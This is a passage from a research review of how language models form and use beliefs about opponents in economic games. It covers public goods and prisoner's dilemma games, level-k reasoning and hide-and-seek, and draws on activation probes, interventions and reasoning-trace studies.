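The traces from the first experiment don't show whether the models' expectations changed. The models rarely mentioned playing against themselves, although some noted that both players were AIs with similar reasoning abilities. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash score how cooperative each trace sounded, and more cooperative traces usually went with larger contributions. That score combines a model's own inclination to cooperate with its prediction of what the co-player will do. The researchers say they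 are unsure why the label made a difference.

A third experiment used real copies, with four instances of the same model playing together under both labels. When told to prioritise the common good, Claude Sonnet 4 gave up to 2.5 points more per round if the prompt said it was playing itself, and Llama gave up to 1.5 points more, the opposite of the label's effect on both models in the first experiment. With the same label, Llama gave less when told to maximise its own payoff, Qwen gave more, and GPT-4o showed no significant change under any goal.

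Because the co-players were real copies, their contributions could also be used to check forecasts. Before the first round, a researcher could ask each model how much its co-players will contribute, once with each label. If a model's forecast and its own contribution rose together, a change in belief would be a more likely explanation. Comparing the forecast with what the copies gave would also show how well the model predicts itself.

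## Do models act on what they expect?

A good forecast helps a player only if the player uses it. In the sequential prisoner's dilemma run by Bauer and colleagues, GPT-4 expected a human to cooperate 65 per cent of the time if it cooperated first and 59 per cent of the time if it defected first. Under those expectations, its average payoff would be $0.65 \times 30 + 0.35 \times 5 = 21.25$ for cooperating and $0.59 \times 50 + 0.41 \times 10 = 33.6$ for defecting. GPT-4 still cooperated 88 per cent of the time. The same calculation for people gives nearly equal payoffs, 17.25 for cooperating and 18 for defecting, and 57 per cent of them cooperated.

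GPT-4 may simply like cooperating. Nobody had told it to earn as much as possible, and a player who values fairness can sensibly give up 12 points for it. But its forecasts may also have had nothing to do with its choice. To find out, researchers have to look at the steps between the evidence and the move, any of which can fail:

- **Evidence to internal belief.** The model reads the rules, the co-player label and any past moves, but may form a wrong expectation or none at all.
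- **Internal belief to stated belief.** The forecast the model writes down may be less accurate than the information in its activations.
- **Belief to best response.** The model may fail to work out which action is best given what it expects.
- **Best response to action.** The model may work out the best action and still choose another, for example because it favours a certain answer letter.

### Acting on a belief the researcher supplies

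Researchers can skip the first two steps by telling the model what to believe. Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli told eight models how deeply their opponents reasoned, then checked whether each model chose the best response. They used the 11–20 money request game, a beauty contest with a target of 90 per cent of the average, and a matrix game they invented so that no model could have memorised the answer.

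In the matrix game, the model picks a row from A to F, the opponent picks a column from K to P, and both receive the same number of points. A level-0 opponent picks a column at random. Working through the published payoffs gives a different best reply to each of the first six kinds of opponent:

| Opponent's level | Opponent plays | Model's best reply | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | a random column | C | 63.7 on average |
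| 1 | K | B | 77 |
| 2 | N | D | 82 |
| 3 | O | E | 85 |
| 4 | P | F | 94 |
| 5 | M | A | 96 |

The model has to reason about both players to get these answers. A level-3 opponent plays O because it expects a level-2 row player to choose B, and that row player chooses B because it expects a level-1 column player to choose K. A model that miscounts the levels will pick the wrong letter.

Most of the models could best-respond to opponents who reasoned fairly deeply, and the reasoning models did clearly better than the others. Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli chart each model's accuracy but don't give the exact numbers. The amount of text a model produced did not explain how well it did. The models had the most trouble with the beauty contest, apparently because it requires multiplying decimals, while the other two games only require comparing whole numbers.

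Scores also often improved with a tolerance of 10 per cent instead of 5 per cent. But in this version of the game, each level is 10 per cent below the one before, so a model that takes one step too many gives an answer 10 per cent too low, right at the looser limit. Some of the extra correct answers could therefore come from models that miscounted levels rather than multiplied badly.

The prompts also included instructions to reason through the levels one by one. The experiment therefore shows that strong models can act on a belief about an opponent when given both the belief and the method, but not that they do so unprompted.

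Some models stopped working out best responses when they weren't given a belief about their opponent. In the 11–20 game against experts, the models that chose from the equilibrium range of 15 to 20 nearly always picked the same one or two numbers, even at a higher temperature. This does no harm in a single game, but in repeated play, an opponent who noticed that a model always asked for 15 could ask for 14 and collect 34.

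The models' explanations didn't always match their requests either. When DeepSeek R1 mentioned the Nash equilibrium in this game, it chose from the equilibrium range in 332 of 345 cases. DeepSeek V3 did so in only 103 of 466, and the standard version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 28 of 177. A model can mention the equilibrium only to reject it, so these counts don't prove that the models contradicted themselves. But if a model expects equilibrium play, a request below 15 is a mistake, because asking for 14 earns 19 on average and anything lower earns less.

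### Matching what others are said to give

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) used a public goods game in which four players each had 20 tokens, and each token in the pot returned 0.4 tokens to every player. The prompt asked a model to suppose that the other three would each contribute a given amount, from 0 to 20 tokens, and then asked for its own contribution. The slope in the table is how much the model's contribution rose for each extra token it was told to assume each of the others would give, and the range covers five temperature settings.

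| Player | Slope |
|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.12 to 0.23 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.25 to 0.34 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.47 to 0.70 |
| People who cooperate conditionally | 0.5 to 0.7 |

A selfish player would contribute nothing regardless of what the other players gave, so the slope of its contributions against theirs would be 0. The largest of the three models gave more when the other players gave more, about as strongly as people do, while the smallest mostly ignored what the other players gave.

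The slopes also show how much a co-player label could affect contributions. If the models expected 5 more tokens from AIs than from humans, the 32B model would give AIs about 2.4 to 3.5 more tokens, but the 1.5B model would give them only about 0.6 to 1.2 more. A researcher who looked only at contributions could easily miss a large difference in what the 1.5B model expects from AIs and from humans.

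The slopes measure how the model responds to a number in the prompt, not to its own forecast, although Teo describes the design as having the model state a belief about the others and then best-respond to it. The paper includes a prompt that asks the model to predict the others' contributions but reports no results from it, so we don't know how closely these models follow their own beliefs.

Teo also concludes that the models don't revise their beliefs as a game goes on. Over ten rounds, people's contributions fell by 0.91 tokens a round, while the average contribution rose by 0.13 to 0.24 tokens a round for every model size. However, contributions can stay steady even when players fully update their beliefs. Suppose each player gives 4 tokens plus 0.6 of what it expects the others to give on average. If they all expect 10, they all give 10, and they are right to expect 10 again in the next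 round. In a human group, a few people who give little can start a decline by lowering everyone else's expectations, but a group of copies of one model may have no such low contributors.

The last round is a better test of whether a model thinks ahead. When the prompt announced the final round, the 32B model still gave its usual amount at all but one temperature, while people gave somewhat less. This suggests the model wasn't cooperating just to encourage cooperation later. But it is little evidence of what the model believes, because a player who likes to match the others' contributions has no reason to stop in the last round if it expects them to continue.

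### Beliefs that the model holds but doesn't use

Sobotka and colleagues looked for the failure inside the model. They tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-20b, mainly in repeated games with two actions and random payoffs. The opponent chose each action with a fixed probability that the model had to infer from past rounds. The models had to reply with a single letter and could not reason in writing first.

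The beliefs decoded from the models' activations were usually more accurate than the ones the models stated. But Llama's decoded beliefs changed by about the right amount after each move only early in a game, and later they changed too little. By round 10, the changes matched those that probability theory requires less than half as well as they had at the start. The opponent's first and most recent moves were also much easier to recover from Llama's activations than the moves in between.

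Even so, poor beliefs explained little of the models' poor play. Sobotka and colleagues calculated that if each model had always best-responded to its decoded belief, its expected payoff would have been higher in about 95 per cent of games.

That figure makes the models look worse than they were, because the comparison uses the model's full set of action probabilities. A model that gave the best action a 99 per cent chance would still count as falling short. The size of the loss is more informative. Llama closed 34.4 per cent of the gap between random and optimal play. With two actions, that is like picking the better one about 67 per cent of the time, with games weighted by how much is at stake. Best-responding to its decoded beliefs would have closed 96.2 per cent of the remaining gap. The models also failed to best-respond to the beliefs they stated, so the finding doesn't depend on trusting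 the decoding method.

Part of this loss may have nothing to do with beliefs about the opponent. In about half of all games with random payoffs, one of the two actions is better whatever the opponent does. In the paper's sample prompt, for example, action A earns 4.2 or 4.4 points, depending on the opponent, and action B earns 9.6 or 7.9. A model that chose A would have failed to compare the payoffs, because no belief about the opponent could make A the better choice. The results pool these games with those where the better action depends on the opponent, so we can't tell how much of the loss comes from each kind.

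The models also had a bias towards the letter A. When A was the best response to the decoded belief, they often gave it a probability above 90 per cent. When B was the best response, they gave it a much lower probability that varied widely between games. The bias towards A remained when the prompt listed B first, so it came from the letter rather than its position. Researchers who always use A for "cooperate" could mistake this bias for trust.

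### Changing the belief inside the model

To test whether the decoded beliefs influence the moves, Sobotka and colleagues altered the activations to push the model towards expecting a different opponent strategy. They then checked whether the model's choices moved closer to those it makes when the opponent actually plays that strategy. In the two-action games, its choices moved closer in around 70 per cent of trials, compared with 50 per cent by chance. In a poker game, the figure for gpt-oss-20b was near 50 per cent.

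The decoded belief therefore has some causal effect on the move, at least in the simpler games. The true effect may be larger than 70 per cent suggests. If one action is best against every opponent, a sensible player won't change its move when its belief changes, so such games can't show much effect. The altered activations may also be only part of a wider representation the model uses to choose. Sobotka and colleagues accept this possibility but argue that the model would still be failing to use accurate information readily available to it.

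They also wrote the decoded belief into the prompt. This changed the models' choices much more than the belief did when it was only in the activations, and it reduced the bias towards A. But it didn't consistently raise their payoffs, so the models didn't reliably respond well to the written forecast even though it changed their choices.

Newer models are better at acting on their stated beliefs. GPT-5.4 mini, which answered without reasoning, would have earned more by best-responding to its own stated beliefs in only 8.5 per cent of two-action games, but in 28.1 per cent of three-action games. It also had a letter bias, but towards B. The letter bias mostly disappeared in GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which reasoned before answering.

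### Beliefs inside a reasoning trace

*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* reports more favourable results. It studies one reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, in 250 games of the repeated prisoner's dilemma against five scripted opponents. After each sentence of the model's reasoning, the researchers asked it two multiple-choice questions, one about what kind of opponent it faced and one about its next move. The probabilities it gave to the answers show how its belief about the opponent and its intended move developed as it reasoned.

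In one round against an opponent that always cooperated, the model first leaned towards cooperating. About halfway through its reasoning, it became confident that the opponent would cooperate whatever the model did. Within as few as five more sentences, it had switched to defection, which earns the most against such an opponent.

Across the 250 games, the model typically settled on a belief about its opponent before it settled on an action. Changes in its belief predicted later changes in its intended action better than the reverse. Its belief settled 29 per cent of the way through the reasoning against an opponent that always defected, 40 per cent against one that always cooperated, and 88 per cent against tit-for-tat. It usually didn't settle on an action until the last few sentences. Against most opponents, the model was also more likely to choose the best action when it had identified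 the opponent correctly.

Against tit-for-tat, the model mostly went wrong by misidentifying its opponent. In almost half of these rounds, it ended up believing that it faced another kind of opponent. In 94.6 per cent of those rounds, it had correctly identified tit-for-tat earlier and then changed its mind. Once both players have started defecting, tit-for-tat looks exactly like an opponent that always defects, and the prompt showed only the last ten rounds. The model then kept defecting, which made sense given its mistaken belief but also prevented it from discovering the mistake.

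The exception was an opponent that cooperated until the model first defected, then defected forever. Before that first defection, identifying this opponent correctly was not linked to choosing well. Until then, it behaves exactly like an opponent that always cooperates, but the best responses to the two are opposite.

### Why the two studies disagree

The most likely reason is that the DeepSeek model could reason before moving, while the models tested by Sobotka and colleagues had to answer immediately. Writing out a belief puts it in the text that the model reads when it chooses a move. The better results from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which also reasoned first, fit this explanation.

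The games also differ. The prisoner's dilemma is widely discussed, so a model can learn from its training data how to treat an opponent that always defects. When payoffs are random, the model has to work out how to play for each new set.

The studies also measure different things, so both results could be true of one model. Suppose a model chooses A 60 per cent of the time when it believes A is better and 40 per cent of the time when it believes B is better. Its choices shift with its beliefs, as in the trace study, but it still misses most of what it could have gained by always acting on them, as in the experiments on activations.

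The order of events in a trace is weaker evidence that a belief causes an action than an intervention on the belief itself. A sentence noting that the opponent has cooperated every time could change the belief quickly and the action more slowly, even if the belief has no influence on the action. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* partly addresses this by deleting sentences and measuring how much the later text changes. Deleting the sentence about the opponent's record did change the later text, but that sentence carries the evidence as well as the belief, so the result doesn't isolate the belief's effect.

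### Playing well without forecasting well

The repeated hide-and-seek game in *Beyond Successful Play* avoids the problem of games in which one action is always best. Each player chooses one of two places every round. The seeker gains a point if both choose the same place and loses one if they don't, and the hider's scoring is the reverse. The best move therefore depends on what the opponent will do. The opponents are programs, and some try to predict the model's moves and adapt to them.

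The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on examples of good moves. In 50-round matches against one of the adaptive opponents, its average score as seeker rose from −13.5 to 2.3, which means its share of rounds won rose from 36.5 to 52.3 per cent. Another version, trained to write out a prediction before each move, also improved in both roles.

This second version still forecast poorly. On recorded games, its estimates of the opponent's next move had a mean squared error of 0.131, while answering 50 per cent every time would have given an error of 0.052. The training may mainly have made the model harder to predict. In this game, a player can break even on average against any opponent without forecasting anything, by tossing a coin to choose each move. The forecasting test used only six short matches and a different prompt from live play, so the exact figures are only rough.

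Sobotka and colleagues found a similar separation in their two-action games. When models had to work out an opponent's type from its payoffs, the type was hardest to decode from their activations, but Llama chose the best response 94 per cent of the time and Qwen 86 per cent. The models may have responded directly to the opponent's past moves without using its type.

Unlike the untrained open models, GPT-5.4 had more trouble inferring from past play what its opponent expected it to do next than acting on that belief. When the researchers supplied the opponent's actual belief, the share of GPT-5.4's decisions that matched the best action rose from 66.7 to 96.3 per cent. This is a large improvement, though each condition had only 54 decisions.

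Whether a model loses more points through bad predictions or bad choices therefore seems to depend on the model and the opponent. A model that answers at once loses most of its points by choosing poor actions when its opponent plays each action at a fixed rate, since such an opponent is easy to forecast by counting its moves. An adaptive opponent is much harder to forecast, and a model that can reason before it moves loses most of its points there by predicting the opponent's moves badly.

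### Asking for a prediction first

If a model has a useful expectation that it doesn't act on, asking it to write the expectation down before moving might help. *Beyond Successful Play* cites experiments by Akata and colleagues (2025) in which prompting a model to predict its partner's next move could improve coordination in repeated games.

Prompting a model for a forecast can change its belief as well as measure it. If the model then plays better, this shows that it can use a written forecast, but not that it relied on an unwritten one before. It may not have formed any forecast until prompted.

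Asking a model to predict its opponent's move before choosing its own can also make it play worse. In hide-and-seek, one prompt asked only for a move, while a longer one first asked for the opponent's strategy, a prediction of its next move and the best reply. With the longer prompt, GPT-5.4 scored 9 points more per match as hider against an adaptive opponent, and its score as seeker didn't clearly change. Against a simple opponent that repeats its last move after a win and switches after a loss, the longer prompt lowered Qwen2.5-32B's score by 26.8 points as seeker and 31.9 as hider. The hider's instructions were ambiguous, which may explain part of the drop in that role. Writing down a wrong prediction may also have committed Qwen to the wrong move.

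### Forecast or justification?

A written forecast may also be a justification for a move the model already favoured. A model inclined to defect could write that its co-player will probably defect, and the forecast and the move would then agree. Asking for the forecast first doesn't rule this out, because the model may already be inclined to defect before it writes anything.

The trace study gives some evidence against this for one model, since its belief usually settled well before its action did. But the model's written reasoning left things out. The researchers used a model's activations to identify words it was close to producing. In one game against tit-for-tat, they traced the idea of exploiting the opponent from 605 tokens before the word "exploit" appeared in the model's reasoning. An inclination towards a move may therefore come before the stated reasons for it.

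Hide-and-seek could be used to test directly whether models act on their forecasts. A researcher could show a model the recorded history of an opponent that chooses the left-hand place 70 per cent of the time, whatever others do. The model would see this history once as seeker and once as hider, and give a forecast and a move each time. If it acts on an accurate forecast, it should predict about a 70 per cent chance of left in both roles, then go left as seeker and right as hider. If it instead goes left both times, and predicts left as seeker and right as hider, its forecast is probably following its choice.

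In practice, the word "belief" is useful when the same expectation explains a model's choices in several situations. The two checks that Yamin and colleagues applied to medical diagnosis rest on a similar idea, that decisions should be consistent with stated probabilities.

Sobotka and colleagues define an internal belief as the most accurate estimate that a simple probe can read from the model's activations, whether or not the model uses it. By this definition, Llama can have a very accurate belief about its opponent and still act as if it had none. By the coherence standard, however, information that never affects the model's choices isn't yet a belief. Under either definition, Llama loses points it could have won. But to predict whether a model will treat humans and AIs differently, it is more useful to know which expectations affect its choices than which ones a probe can read.

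### Which studies varied the label

Of these studies, only Junqué de Fortuny and Cappelli compared opponents labelled as humans with opponents labelled as LLMs, in a separate experiment from the one where they imposed beliefs. When they imposed beliefs, they always described the opponents as human in the beauty-contest prompt and mentioned only another player in the other two games. Teo calls the co-players "participants", Sobotka and colleagues call the opponent "Player 1", and *Beyond Successful Play* doesn't identify the opponent during normal play. The opponents in the trace study differed only in their scripts.

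These experiments can therefore show whether models act on what they expect from a particular opponent, but not whether an expectation has the same influence when it comes from the word "human" or "AI" as when it comes from ten rounds of play or an explicit statement in the prompt.

The experiment that did vary the label comes closest to showing that models act on what they expect, since some models wrote that they were reasoning further because LLMs would do so too. But the models' beliefs were inferred mostly from their guesses, so the experiment can't independently test whether the guesses followed the beliefs. The models were also prompted to choose the action with the highest expected payoff, based on what they believed their opponent would do. They might not connect their moves to their expectations without that instruction.
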